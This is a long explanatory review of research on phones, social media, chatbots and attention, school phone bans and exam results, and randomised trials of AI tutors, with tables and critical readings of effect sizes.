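Lawyers suing social media companies have obtained years of internal emails, surveys and slides. The public evidence on chatbots is largely what the companies chose to publish, and it contains nothing like TikTok's description of compulsive use as "rampant". ChatGPT also appeared only in November 2022, so nobody has yet followed children who used it from primary school to adulthood.

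Much chatbot use is also practical. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity. The researchers cite an analysis of 1.1 million conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. An office worker who spends four hours a day with a chatbot may just be doing her job, though using it could still improve or erode her skills.

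The legal case against chatbot companies may be stronger in one respect, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, whereas Meta can argue that other people's posts caused the harm. Stan reports that courts have rejected attempts to use Section 230 to defend chatbots. Companies can still argue that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots write.

Chatbots may also provide better evidence of unwanted use than social media feeds do. A feed records that someone kept scrolling, but not whether she meant to stop. Someone talking to a companion may write that she has to go to bed, and the company can see how its chatbot replied and whether she was still chatting an hour later.

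## Weighing the evidence on attention

People who say that phones and social media damage attention can mean three things. A device may distract people while it is nearby or in use. Heavy use may weaken their attention even when the device is off. Or attention spans may have shrunk across whole societies. Reason (2025) quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt describing "the global destruction of the human ability to pay attention".

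The evidence is strongest for distraction, at least when a phone interrupts people or they pick it up. One fairly large trial and many correlations suggest that heavy use may weaken attention afterwards. There is very little evidence that whole societies have lost the ability to concentrate.

A student whose phone merely distracts her in lectures can solve the problem by switching it off. If years of scrolling have weakened her attention, she will also struggle in an exam hall where nobody has a phone.

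### How researchers measure attention

Sustained attention is the ability to stay on one dull task for minutes without lapses. In one common test, photographs of cities and mountains fade into one another. The person presses a key for every city but not for mountains, which make up 10% of the pictures. Someone whose mind wanders will miss cities or press for mountains out of habit. The test is an objective measure, but five minutes of it may not predict how well someone reads a novel.

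Questionnaires cover more of daily life by asking people how often they lose focus or act on autopilot. The answers depend on how people judge themselves, and someone who has just read that phones ruin concentration may notice more lapses.

Studies of children often use symptom scales for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Children or their parents rate symptoms such as being easily distracted or failing to finish tasks. As with the addiction questionnaires, a high score is not a diagnosis.

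Researchers can also use software that logs every switch between apps or windows. The logs record behaviour precisely but can't show why a person switched.

### A silent phone on the desk

The best-known experiments on distraction used phones that were silenced and not in use. In *Brain Drain*, Ward, Duke and colleagues (2017) analysed results from 520 students whom they had randomly assigned to put their silenced phones face down on the desk, keep them in a pocket or bag, or leave them in another room. The students then solved sums while memorising letters, which tests working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They also took a reasoning test in which they picked the missing piece of a pattern.

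Students with the phone on the desk did worse than those who had left it in another room. Most students thought the phone's location had made no difference to them.

In a second experiment, with 275 students, some phones were switched off. Students again did worse on the memory test when the phone was on the desk, whether or not it was switched on. But its location did not affect their sustained attention. Ward and colleagues concluded that people can ignore a phone and stay on task, but that ignoring it uses some of their mental capacity. The effect was small. The phone's location accounted for about 1% to 3% of the variation in memory scores.

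*Reexamining the "brain drain" effect* (Ruiz Pardo and Minda, 2022) repeated the second experiment with the same tasks and found no effect on memory or attention. Three papers have since pooled the experiments on phone presence: *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist* (Böttger, Poschik and Zierer, 2023), *Does the mere presence of a smartphone impact cognitive performance* (Parry, 2024), and *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions* (Hartanto, Lua and colleagues, 2024). The table gives their results in standard deviations (SD). A minus sign means people did worse with a phone present.

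| Analysis | Studies | All tasks | Memory | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Böttger and colleagues | 22 | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.07, not significant |
| Parry | 27 | Not calculated | −0.20 | −0.14, not significant |
| Hartanto and colleagues | 33 | −0.02, not significant | −0.13 | Not calculated |

Ward told Scientific American that Parry's results support the idea that phones interfere with working memory more than with sustained attention. However, Hartanto and colleagues found signs that their data overrepresented experiments with striking memory results. When they adjusted for this, the memory effect shrank to −0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero.

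Most of the experiments were also very small. Parry estimated that they typically had only a 5% to 20% chance of detecting effects of the size he found, which makes many of the failures to find an effect weak evidence that there is none.

The effect has not clearly appeared in classrooms either. Le Roux, Parry and Feldman (2025), in *Does the mere presence of smartphones impact cognition*, gave a reasoning test to 195 boys and 115 girls at two South African high schools. Boys with phones on their desks averaged 13.0 correct answers out of 20, and those with phones in their bags averaged 12.4. Ward's theory predicts the opposite, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for differences between classes. The case for banning phones in schools therefore has to depend mainly on what pupils do with them.

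### When the phone interrupts

The evidence is much clearer when people use their phones or receive messages. University at Albany's *UAlbany Analysis Finds Mobile Phone Distractions Adversely Affect Learning in Young Adults* describes a meta-analysis of 27 experiments with 2,245 people. Phone distractions had a medium-sized negative effect on how much people remembered from lectures and reading combined, and a large negative effect for lectures alone. Only four experiments tested reading, and their results were mixed.

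In *Attention hijacked*, Fournier, Fournel and colleagues (2026) measured how long an interruption lasts. They gave 180 students a Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the letters in a word like "blue" printed in red. Notifications appeared on the computer screen as they worked. The researchers convinced a third of the students that the notifications were their own messages, showed another third messages meant for someone else, and showed the rest pop-ups too blurred to read.

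A notification slowed people's responses for about seven seconds. The delay was largest for students who believed the messages were their own. But it also occurred with the blurred pop-ups, so part of the distraction comes simply from something appearing on the screen.

The students received more than 100 notifications a day on average (Dolan, 2026, *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*). A hundred interruptions of seven seconds come to about 12 minutes a day. But people slow down in those seconds rather than stop working, and many notifications arrive when they are doing nothing demanding. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the time people spend reading and answering messages, which could be much longer.

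Students who received more notifications and checked their phones more often were more easily distracted in the experiment. Total screen time was a weaker predictor of distraction. Frequent interruptions may have made these students more distractible, or distractible people may simply check their phones more.

Smaller visual cues don't reliably distract people. In *Are social media notifications distracting*, researchers showed people social media logos with notification badges during a visual memory test. The badges lowered performance in one experiment but not in two others.

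Trials in daily life have given mixed results. In *Silence Your Phones*, Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016) asked students to keep their phones silent and out of sight for one week, and to keep alerts on and their phones nearby for another. Half did the weeks in the opposite order. Students reported more inattention and hyperactivity in the week with alerts. Since they knew what they had changed, some may have reported what they expected to feel. The researchers also changed the alerts and the phone's location together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

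*Beyond the Buzz* (2025) describes a randomised trial of 205 people, some of whom turned off their notifications for a week. This did not clearly change how often they checked their phones, how long they used them or how distracted they felt, and it made them more afraid of missing out. People who get no alerts may check their phones just in case, which could explain why batched notifications worked better than none in the trial by Fitz and colleagues.

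### Two weeks without mobile internet

Testing for a lasting effect is harder, because researchers have to change people's use long enough to matter and then measure their attention. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, did this with 467 iPhone users in the US and Canada, aged 32 on average. An app blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer.

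The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to start the block at once and the rest to start two weeks later, so the people still waiting served as a control group for the first two weeks. Everyone took the test with cities and mountains at the start, after two weeks and after four.

Many people found the block too hard. Only 266 of the 467 participants set up the app properly, and only 119 kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. Even so, among those in the immediate-start group who sent in their records, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161.

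The table shows average scores on the attention test for the 244 people who completed it all three times. Higher scores mean fewer mistakes.

| Group | Start | After two weeks | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked internet in weeks 1 and 2 | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Blocked internet in weeks 3 and 4 | 2.85 | 2.81 | 3.00 |

Over the first two weeks, the group whose mobile internet was blocked gained 0.16 points, while the control group lost 0.04. The difference of 0.20 points is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The control group then improved during its own two-week block. Practice is unlikely to explain the gains, because the control group had not improved the second time it took the test.

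Castelo and colleagues report an effect size of 0.24 for the first group, but they calculated it by dividing the average gain by the spread of individual gains, not by the spread of scores, so it isn't directly comparable with the SD figures from other studies. They also say the improvement is about as large as the decline in sustained attention over ten years of ageing.

That comparison makes the result sound more certain than it is. Participants knew when their internet was blocked, and 83% had said at the start that they were motivated to cut down phone use. Some may have tried harder on the test after two weeks of effort. Expectations can also affect self-reports. The control group reported fewer lapses of attention after the first two weeks, although nothing had changed on their phones and their test scores had not improved.

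The people who kept to the block also gained only slightly more than the whole group, 0.26 against 0.23 on the researchers' measure. If the block caused the improvement, we would expect a larger difference. But others blocked the internet some of the time, which would narrow the gap.

The improvement might also reflect fewer interruptions during the test rather than better attention. Participants took the five-minute test online, outside a laboratory, where a phone without internet access would interrupt them less than one with working apps. Researchers could have ruled this out by testing everyone in a room without phones.

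The trial blocked email, news, maps and games as well as social media, so a court couldn't attribute the result to Instagram or TikTok. Castelo and colleagues examined whether time spent offline, sleep, self-control and social life could explain the improvements. These factors helped explain why people felt better, but not why they did better on the attention test.

About half of the original participants are missing from the attention results, and those who finished the study had better attention at the start than those who dropped out. Dropout rates were similar in the two study groups, so this probably didn't cause the difference between the groups. But it makes the result a poor guide to people who already find it hard to concentrate.

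If the effect is real, any damage to attention does not look permanent, because people who had used smartphones heavily for years improved within two weeks. The trial was too short to show how long the improvement lasts. Two weeks after the first group got its internet back, its average score had slipped from 2.91 to 2.85, which could be chance, but its members were still using their phones less than before the trial.

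### Short videos and the people who choose them

A correlation between short videos and poor attention has attracted more publicity than the trial. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 studies covering 98,299 people. Those who used short video more tended to have poorer attention, with a correlation of about −0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

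With a correlation of −0.38, someone whose short-video use is one SD above average would typically have attention 0.38 SD below average, around the 35th percentile. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 14%. The other 86% of the variation in attention is unrelated to short-video use. The 14% doesn't measure how much of anyone's inattention short videos caused.

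A correlation of this size could arise even if short videos had no effect on attention. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 were inattentive before they saw TikTok. Short clips suit them, so 60% become heavy users, compared with 18% of the other 800.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Others | 144 | 656 | 800 |
| Share who are inattentive | 45% | 11% | 20% |

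With these invented figures, a survey would show that heavy users were four times as likely to be inattentive and that the correlation between heavy use and poor attention was 0.38, even though no one's attention had changed. Real videos might well have some effect too.

esanum's *TikTok and Co* notes that many of the studies surveyed people only once, and the researchers call for experiments and studies that follow people over time. Reason objects that the findings about attention and other mental abilities come from just 14 Chinese studies of people with addictive use, so the total of 98,299 participants makes the evidence on attention look more extensive than it is.

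Impulsiveness can also confound studies of addictive use. An impulsive person may score high on an addiction questionnaire and do badly on a test of attention because of that impulsiveness, whether or not short videos made it worse.

### Following children for years

Studies that follow children over time can at least show whether heavy media use or attention problems came first. In an early one, *Association of Digital Media Use With Subsequent Symptoms of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Among Adolescents* (2018), Chaelin Ra and colleagues surveyed 2,587 students aged 15 and 16 in Los Angeles County, none of whom had significant ADHD symptoms at the start. The researchers asked how often the students did each of 14 digital activities, such as checking social media, texting and streaming video, and then surveyed them repeatedly for two years.

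Among students who did none of the activities many times a day, an average of 4.6% had ADHD symptoms at the later surveys. The figure was 10.5% among those who did all 14 that often, but there were only 51 of them. The students reported both their media use and their own symptoms, so students who tended to give extreme answers could have raised the correlation. The study also could not separate social media from everything else they did on screens.

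Nivins, Mooney and colleagues (2025) addressed some of these problems in *Digital media, Genetics and Risk for ADHD Symptoms in Children*. They followed more than 8,000 US children for four years from about age 10. They asked separately about social media, video games, and television or online video, and had parents rate the children's symptoms. Children who used social media more became slightly more inattentive over time, whereas those who watched more television or played more video games did not.

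The researchers also calculated a genetic risk score for ADHD for each child by adding up the effects of many common gene variants. These scores did not explain the link with social media. But they capture only part of the inherited risk, so children with the same score can still differ in how prone they are to ADHD.

The order in which inattention and social media use develop gives some support to the idea that social media affects attention. EMJ's *How Social Media Shapes Children’s Attention Over Time* reports that children with symptoms of inattention did not later use social media more, although we would expect them to if inattentive children were simply drawn to it. But a third factor could still affect both. If a child's parents separate when she is 12, for example, they may supervise her phone less, and she may find it harder to concentrate for reasons unrelated to the phone. Parents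 who see a child scrolling all evening may also be quicker to call her inattentive.

Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) overstated the evidence when it said that the data indicated "a causal effect". The children's use was not randomly assigned, and Nivins and colleagues described the effect on each child as small.

*Social Media Use Damages Children's Ability to Focus, Linked to ADHD*, from the Consumers' Association of Penang, reports an estimate that one more hour of social media a day for every child would increase ADHD diagnoses by about 30%. A small average effect could do that, because many children have symptom scores just below the level that leads to a diagnosis. If 5% of children were above that level, worsening everyone's symptoms by about 0.13 standard deviations would raise the share to 6.5%, an increase of 30%. But this assumes that social media causes the symptoms and that doctors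 diagnose everyone above a fixed score. The estimate also doesn't mean that another hour gives a child a 30% chance of developing ADHD.

Ra studied older teenagers who rated themselves, and Nivins studied younger ones whose parents rated them. Both found more symptoms after heavier use, and their agreement adds some weight to the finding because the ages and raters differed. Neither tested whether the children could still concentrate on a task with no phone in the room, so they provide less direct evidence about sustained attention than Castelo's trial does.

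### What the 47 seconds measure

News stories often say that the average attention span has fallen to 47 seconds. The figure comes from Gloria Mark, who studies computer use at the University of California, Irvine, and popularised it in her book *Attention Span* (2023). In 2004 her team timed office workers with stopwatches and found that they spent about two and a half minutes on a screen before switching to another. By 2012 the average was 75 seconds, measured by software on people's computers, and in studies from about 2016 onwards it was around 47 seconds.

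These figures measure how long people stay on one screen, not how long they can pay attention. An accountant copying numbers from an email into a spreadsheet may switch windows every ten seconds while concentrating on one task. Another worker may leave a report open for ten minutes while thinking about something else. Workers also have more programs and messages to switch between than they did in 2004. The change from stopwatches to software makes the early and later figures harder to compare.

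Mark's data are still good evidence that office workers switch screens more often than they used to. This could make their work slower or more tiring even if they can concentrate as well as ever.

To find out whether the ability itself has declined, researchers need to give the same test to similar people over many years. In *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (2024), Denise Andrzejewski, Elisabeth Zeilinger and Jakob Pietschnig came close by pooling d2 test results from 32 countries, covering 1990 to 2021. In the d2 test, people search rows of similar letters for the right ones as fast as they can.

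Adults' concentration scores rose moderately over that period. Children became faster but made more mistakes, so their overall scores did not clearly improve. The test takes only a few minutes, so it could miss a decline in the ability to read for an hour. The people who took it in 1990 may also have differed from those who took it later. But if smartphones had destroyed the ability to pay attention, adults' scores should not have gone up.

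### AI tools and attention

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether AI tools affect sustained attention. Trials of chatbots usually measure how well people work or learn rather than their attention. A student who has a chatbot write his essay may remember little of it even though his attention is as good as before.

Chatbots might help or harm attention. A chatbot might save a programmer from searching through a dozen browser tabs, so she switches tasks less often. But she might also get into the habit of opening another app whenever she waits for an answer, or of asking for a summary whenever a text gets difficult.

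Researchers could test this quite easily. Zhao and colleagues have already persuaded people to give up AI assistants for two weeks. If they repeated that trial and tested everyone's attention before and after, in a room without phones or chatbots, they could see whether people concentrated better after the break.

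## Weighing the evidence on phones, social media and school results

Phones and social media could lower school results in at least three ways. A pupil who reads messages in a lesson misses part of it and may distract her neighbours. A pupil who scrolls until two in the morning comes to school tired. An hour on TikTok after school may replace an hour of homework or reading, though it may only replace television.

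A school phone ban mainly tests the first of these, because pupils get their phones back at the end of the day. *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (Abrahamsson, 2024) reports that Norwegian teenagers use their phones most between 7 and 9 p.m. *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* (Saffer, 2026) found no sign in early US data that pupils make up for a ban by scrolling more in the evening.

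A school phone ban that leaves exam results unchanged doesn't show that late-night scrolling is harmless. If results rise, losing social media may not be the reason, since pupils also lose games, messages and cameras.

### England and Sweden disagree

For several years the debate rested on one English study. Beland and Murphy (2016), in *Ill Communication*, surveyed schools in four cities about their phone rules. They then compared changes in exam results at schools that had banned phones and schools that had not. Results rose by about 0.07 standard deviations (SD) after a ban, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The lowest-achieving pupils accounted for most of the gain.

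Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors (2019), in *The Impact of Banning Mobile Phones in Swedish Secondary Schools*, used a similar method and got answers from about 75% of schools. They found no effect and could rule out even small gains. IFN's *Mobile ban in Swedish schools is not effective* (2019) gives some of their explanations. Teachers in schools without an official ban may already have kept phones out of their lessons, so a ban would have changed little. Swedish pupils also used phones for schoolwork.

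The phones were also different. Abrahamsson points out that the English results cover 2001 to 2011, when smartphones barely existed. The Swedish data run to 2018. The English gain can therefore have had little to do with social media apps.

### Who gains from a ban

Norwegian middle schools set their own phone rules. Abrahamsson asked them when they had introduced a ban and linked 477 schools to national records. Girls who had a ban throughout their three years of middle school gained 0.08 standard deviations (SD) in average grades and 0.22 SD in the externally marked maths exam. Girls from poorer families gained more. Boys' results did not change, and Abrahamsson suggests that the difference between girls and boys arose because girls used their phones much more.

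The maths figure is surprisingly large compared with the one for grades. Only about a third of the pupils sat the maths exam, and more than half of Norway's middle schools did not answer the survey, so the grades figure of 0.08 SD is safer to rely on.

In Florida, boys gained instead. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) studied a large urban district that made pupils keep silenced phones in their bags all day from August 2023. Every school had the ban, so the researchers used phone location data to compare schools with high and low pupil phone use before it began.

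In the second year, scores rose by 0.6 percentile points more in the heavy-use schools than in the light-use schools, and by 1.1 points more on the spring test. Near the middle of a bell curve, one percentile point is about 0.025 SD, so the spring gain was roughly 0.03 SD. Boys gained 1.4 points on that test, while girls showed no clear gain. The comparison probably understates the ban's effect, because pupils in the light-use schools also reduced their phone use.

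Pupils in the heavy-use schools also had fewer unexcused absences. Figlio and Özek estimate that this could explain nearly half of the gain in middle and high schools. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from pupils turning up rather than from better concentration in lessons.

No large trial has yet randomly assigned phone bans to schools, but Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen tested a ban in ten Indian colleges. Knowledge at Wharton reports that randomly chosen groups of students had to put their phones in a box at the start of each lecture for a semester, and that their grades rose by an average of 0.07 SD. An earlier summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025), gives a gain of 0.086 SD for nearly 17,000 students. Students with lower earlier grades gained 0.161 SD, according to Silicon Canals.

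This is the best evidence that phones in the room can lower grades, because the groups that gave up their phones were chosen at random. But the participants were college students, and schoolchildren who already have to keep their phones out of sight may gain less.

Weaker students gained most in both England and India, which makes that pattern fairly credible. The results for boys and girls contradict each other. Researchers who compare many subgroups will find some differences by chance, so schools have little reason to expect a ban to help one sex more than the other.

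### Locking phones away

Pupils at some US schools seal their phones in magnetically locked pouches when they arrive, carry the pouches all day and unlock them when they leave. In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) compared test scores at 1,777 schools that adopted pouches made by Yondr with scores at similar schools that did not. Two of the economists on the team also helped run the Digital Addiction trial.

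Teachers reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Location signals from phones in the schools had fallen only about 30% by the third year, but those signals also come from teachers' phones and from phones that are switched on without being used.

Average test scores did not rise. The estimated effect was −0.002 standard deviations (SD), and the researchers ruled out gains above about 0.008 SD. A gain of 0.008 SD would move an average pupil up by a third of a percentile point. High schools gained 0.024 SD in maths, or just under one percentile point, while middle schools lost about half as much.

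These figures are for individual pupils, converted from the researchers' figures for school averages. School averages vary less than pupils' own scores, so the original figures look about twice as large. The converted figures are the right ones for comparing the study with others.

The large fall in phone use may have changed so little because pupils found other distractions, such as talking to friends or watching videos on laptops. Enforcing the rule may also have taken up lesson time. Many of the schools already had some restrictions too. In the teacher survey, 62% of the schools that adopted pouches had previously required pupils to keep phones out of sight.

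### A ban on paper and a ban in practice

Pupils often break phone rules, so a study that compares written rules can miss much of the effect of reduced phone use. Rio de Janeiro banned phones in lessons in August 2023 and throughout the school day in February 2024. In *The Educational Impacts of School Phone Bans*, Lichand, Moreno-Louzada and colleagues (2026) compared middle schools that already had strict rules with those that had looser rules or none.

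Although the ban did not change the official rules at the strict schools, the share where principals said most or all pupils used phones in class fell from 40% before the ban to 15% afterwards. At the other schools, it fell from 52% to 19%.

Test scores rose by 0.061 SD more at the schools with looser rules, and the weakest pupils gained most. That figure leaves out whatever the strict schools gained when their own pupils put their phones away. Lichand and colleagues estimated the total in three steps:

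1. After statistical adjustment, the share of schools with heavy phone use fell by 23.9 percentage points among the strict schools and by 34.2 among the others, a difference of 10.3 points.
2. The extra gain of 0.061 SD came with that difference, so each point was worth 0.061/10.3, or about 0.0059 SD.
3. The full fall of 34.2 points was therefore worth 34.2 × 0.0059, or about 0.20 SD.

The researchers measured the 0.061 SD, but the 0.20 SD depends on each point being worth the same everywhere and on what principals remembered in 2025 about phone use before the ban. If the true difference in step 1 were 15 points, the total would be about 0.16 SD.

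Allcott and colleagues did a similar calculation for the pouches and found that removing all of pupils' phone use would raise average scores by no more than 0.04 SD, even if the pouches had removed only a fifth of it. Weak enforcement therefore can't easily explain why the US result is so much smaller than Rio's. Pupils in Rio may have had fewer laptops to turn to, but neither study tested this.

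The English SMART Schools study (2025) compared schools with restrictive and permissive phone rules. Lichand and colleagues report that it found no difference in academic results or mental health, although pupils who used their phones more did worse. Time on the phone outside school may matter more than the school's rule, or pupils who are already struggling may use their phones more. The study did not follow schools through a change of rule, so it can't rule out that schools with worse problems chose stricter rules.

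The table shows how much the comparisons differ.

| Study | What changed | Compared with | Average effect on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beland and Murphy, England | Schools banned phones | Schools without a ban | +0.07 SD |
| Kessel and colleagues, Sweden | Schools banned phones | Schools without a ban | None found |
| Abrahamsson, Norway | Schools introduced strict or lenient bans | Earlier year groups, and schools that acted at other times | +0.08 SD in girls' grades; none for boys |
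| SMART Schools, England | Nothing; schools already had restrictive rules | Schools with permissive rules | None found |
| Figlio and Özek, Florida | A district banned phone use all day | Schools with little phone use beforehand | About +0.03 SD in the second spring |
| Sungu's team, India | Students gave up phones during lectures | Groups without a ban, by chance | +0.07 or +0.086 SD |
| Lichand and colleagues, Rio | A city banned phones | Schools that already had strict rules | +0.06 SD |
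| Allcott and colleagues, US | Schools adopted locked pouches | Similar schools, mostly with weaker rules | About zero |

In Norway, the gains were larger at schools that collected phones or told pupils to leave them at home than at schools that only required silent mode during lessons. That fits the idea that enforcement matters, but the pouch results show that even a strict ban may not raise scores.

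### More suspensions in the first year

The Florida district gave pupils about a month to get used to the ban before punishing them. In the month after enforcement began, the suspension rate was more than double the previous month's and about 25% higher than a year earlier. Suspensions at heavy-use schools rose by 12% in the first year relative to light-use schools. Suspensions served in school rose by about 20% overall and 30% among Black pupils, with no significant rise among White or Hispanic pupils.

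Most of the increase disappeared in the second year, though out-of-school suspensions remained higher in middle and high schools. Suspensions also rose in the US pouch study, by about 16% in the first year, before the effect faded.

A phone ban creates a new offence, so suspensions can rise even if pupils behave no worse. Pupils without phones may also get into more arguments with each other. Either way, suspended pupils miss lessons, so a school gains little if a ban improves attention but leads to more suspensions. The school should check which pupils it is suspending.

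Pupils' well-being also fell by about 0.2 SD in the first year of the pouches, but by the third year it was 0.16 SD higher than it would have been without them. This may not mean that the same pupils recovered, because the first-year fall came mainly from schools that adopted pouches later, while the third-year figure comes from those that adopted them first. Still, a head teacher who judges a ban after a year may see most of its harms and few of its benefits.

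### Social media and later reading scores

Researchers have to look beyond school bans to learn about phone and social media use on evenings and weekends. In JAMA, Nagata and colleagues (2025) grouped US children by how their social media use changed between the ages of about 9 and 13. Children whose use increased went on to score lower on reading and memory tests than those who used little or no social media.

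This is a cohort study, like those that followed children's attention, so the researchers observed the children's use rather than assigning it. A girl who finds reading difficult at 9 may prefer videos to books, and would probably have fallen further behind even without the videos. Researchers can adjust for earlier test scores, but two children with the same score at 9 may already be improving at different rates.

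Sleep is particularly hard to account for. If social media keeps a boy awake, lost sleep is one way it harms his reading. But if he scrolls because he can't sleep, insomnia could cause both the scrolling and the poor scores. A reading or memory test also covers only part of what schools teach, so a lower score doesn't show how much a child's grades fell.

Facebook's early growth is closer to an experiment because the site reached US colleges at different times. Allcott and colleagues report that Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found its arrival worsened students' mental health and academic performance. This supports the idea that social media can affect learning, but findings from college students using an early version of Facebook may not apply to 12-year-olds watching short videos.

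### What PISA shows about devices

PISA is an international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. More than 760,000 students took the 2025 test, and average reading and maths scores in OECD countries fell sharply. The OECD (2026) also found that students tended to do worse when they used devices for leisure at school. In its member countries, 28% of students said that devices distracted their classmates in most or all science lessons.

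Distraction was associated with lower science scores in 59 of 82 education systems, according to Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century due to surge in screen time* (2026). The OECD stopped short of endorsing phone bans. Phones may lower scores in a distracted class, but pupils may also use their phones because the teacher has lost control or they can't follow the lesson.

Australia's education minister, Jason Clare, said the PISA data show that "the more kids are online, the more their results decline". But each student takes PISA only once, so the data can't show that any individual student's results declined. EducationHQ also quotes a researcher who says PISA cannot determine cause and effect.

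The timing of the earlier declines isn't clear evidence that phones caused them either. Figlio and Özek note that average maths scores in OECD countries fell by 20 points, or 0.20 SD, between 2012 and 2022. Sixteen of those points were lost after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic. Science scores fell by 15 points between 2012 and 2018, then rose by about two by 2022. If phones were the main cause, it is hard to see why they would have lowered science scores much more than maths scores before 2018 and only maths scores afterwards.

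Students may also be trying less hard on the test. *Insights and Interpretations* (Schleicher, 2026) points out that PISA results do not affect their grades. The share of students who read quickly but inaccurately nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. Years of skimming feeds could explain the increase, but so could students caring less about a test that doesn't count.

We can't tell from the ban studies how much of the decline phones caused. The gain in high school maths from locked pouches is about an eighth of the 0.20 SD fall, whereas Lichand and colleagues' highest estimate for Rio would match all of it. Neither covers pupils' phone use at night. Teenagers in Türkiye and the Slovak Republic also have phones, yet the share of top performers in science rose there and the share of low performers fell. Any explanation based on phones would have to account for this too.

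## Weighing trials of AI tutors and AI study help

A phone can distract a pupil from her work, but an AI tool can do the work for her or explain a step that her teacher has no time to go over again. How the tool helps depends largely on its instructions. An ordinary chatbot solves a maths problem that a pupil pastes in, whereas a guardrailed tutor gives hints and questions instead of the full answer.

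Results from trials of these tools range from a loss of 0.37 standard deviations (SD) to gains of about the same size. Five questions help to work out what a trial measured:

1. What did the comparison group do?
2. Did pupils take the final test without AI?
3. How long after the teaching did they take it?
4. How much did they use the tool? A trial in which hardly anyone opened it says little about what it does for people who use it.
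5. Did teachers lead its use, or did pupils decide for themselves when to ask for help?

### Answers or hints

The best-known warning comes from a trial in Turkey, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues describe in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). According to the education magazine Tech & Learning, they randomly assigned nearly 1,000 high-school pupils to three groups. One group had no AI tutor. Another had "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and gave away answers. The third had "GPT Tutor", which was instructed to help pupils find the answer themselves. Both tools used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

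Pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the comparison group during practice but 17% lower on a later exam without AI, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026). If the comparison group had averaged 50 marks both times, GPT Base users would have averaged 74 in practice and about 42 in the exam.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026) note in *One Click Away* that GPT Tutor avoided this harm. That is a good reason for a school to choose a tool that gives hints over one that gives answers, though a tool can avoid harm without teaching pupils anything extra. The trial used a 2023 model, but newer models probably haven't solved the problem, because a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is even more tempting to copy from.

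Part of an AI tutor's benefit can come from choosing the next problem rather than from the chat. The Hechinger Report described a Python programming course in which every student had the same AI tutor, which did not give away answers. A random half got a fixed sequence of problems, while the software adjusted the difficulty for the others as they worked. The students whose problems were adjusted did better on the final exam.

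The benefits of AI help can also fade quickly. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with AI help in maths practice, involving more than 6,000 pupils at US middle schools. The help made pupils more accurate on the next question, but the gains on a short test a week later were small and uncertain. Results on that test were most encouraging when the researchers built the AI into practice that pupils had to master before moving on.

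### Compared with a teacher, or with nothing

Several early trials found large gains, though they compared AI tutors with very different alternatives. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller wrote instructions for an AI tutor for each lesson and tested it on 194 physics students (Harvard Gazette (2024)). Each student took two lessons in random order, one with the tutor and one in a well-designed class where students learned in groups. Students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor.

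This was a demanding comparison because the alternative was good teaching. But the trial covered only two lessons, and students took the test immediately after each one. Kestin himself told the journalist Jill Barshay that AI is good at introducing new material, which requires little knowledge of the student. He thought it was worse at tutoring that depends on what a student has already learned.

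The World Bank's programme in Nigeria had a weaker comparison. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that secondary pupils who practised with a GPT-4 chatbot for six weeks gained 0.23 SD in English. The often-quoted figure of 0.31 SD comes from a test that also covered AI and digital skills, which the comparison group had less reason to know. The sessions took place after school, so some of the gain may have come from the extra hours of teaching.

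Oreopoulos and Low report that pupils at 11 schools in Ghana who used a maths tutor on WhatsApp in two weekly sessions improved by about 0.36 standard deviations more than others.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), from Google and the maths platform Eedi, compared AI with human tutors for 165 British pupils. When a pupil's answer revealed a misunderstanding, a chat opened with either an AI model or a human tutor, chosen at random. Pupils did at least as well with the AI, but an expert checked every AI message before it was sent. The result therefore supports AI as a tutor's assistant, and schools can't assume it would hold if they removed the expert to save money.

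A trial is more informative if it compares an AI tutor with both a human tutor and no tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) assigned students preparing for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, to one of these three groups. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

Even a randomised trial can mislead if too many people drop out. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British pupils who revised for GCSE science exams with an AI platform scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. But only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test also took the last one, and the comparison group lost a larger share of its pupils (33% against 28%). If the stronger pupils in that group were the ones who left, the result overstates the platform's effect.

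### Lessons that teachers led

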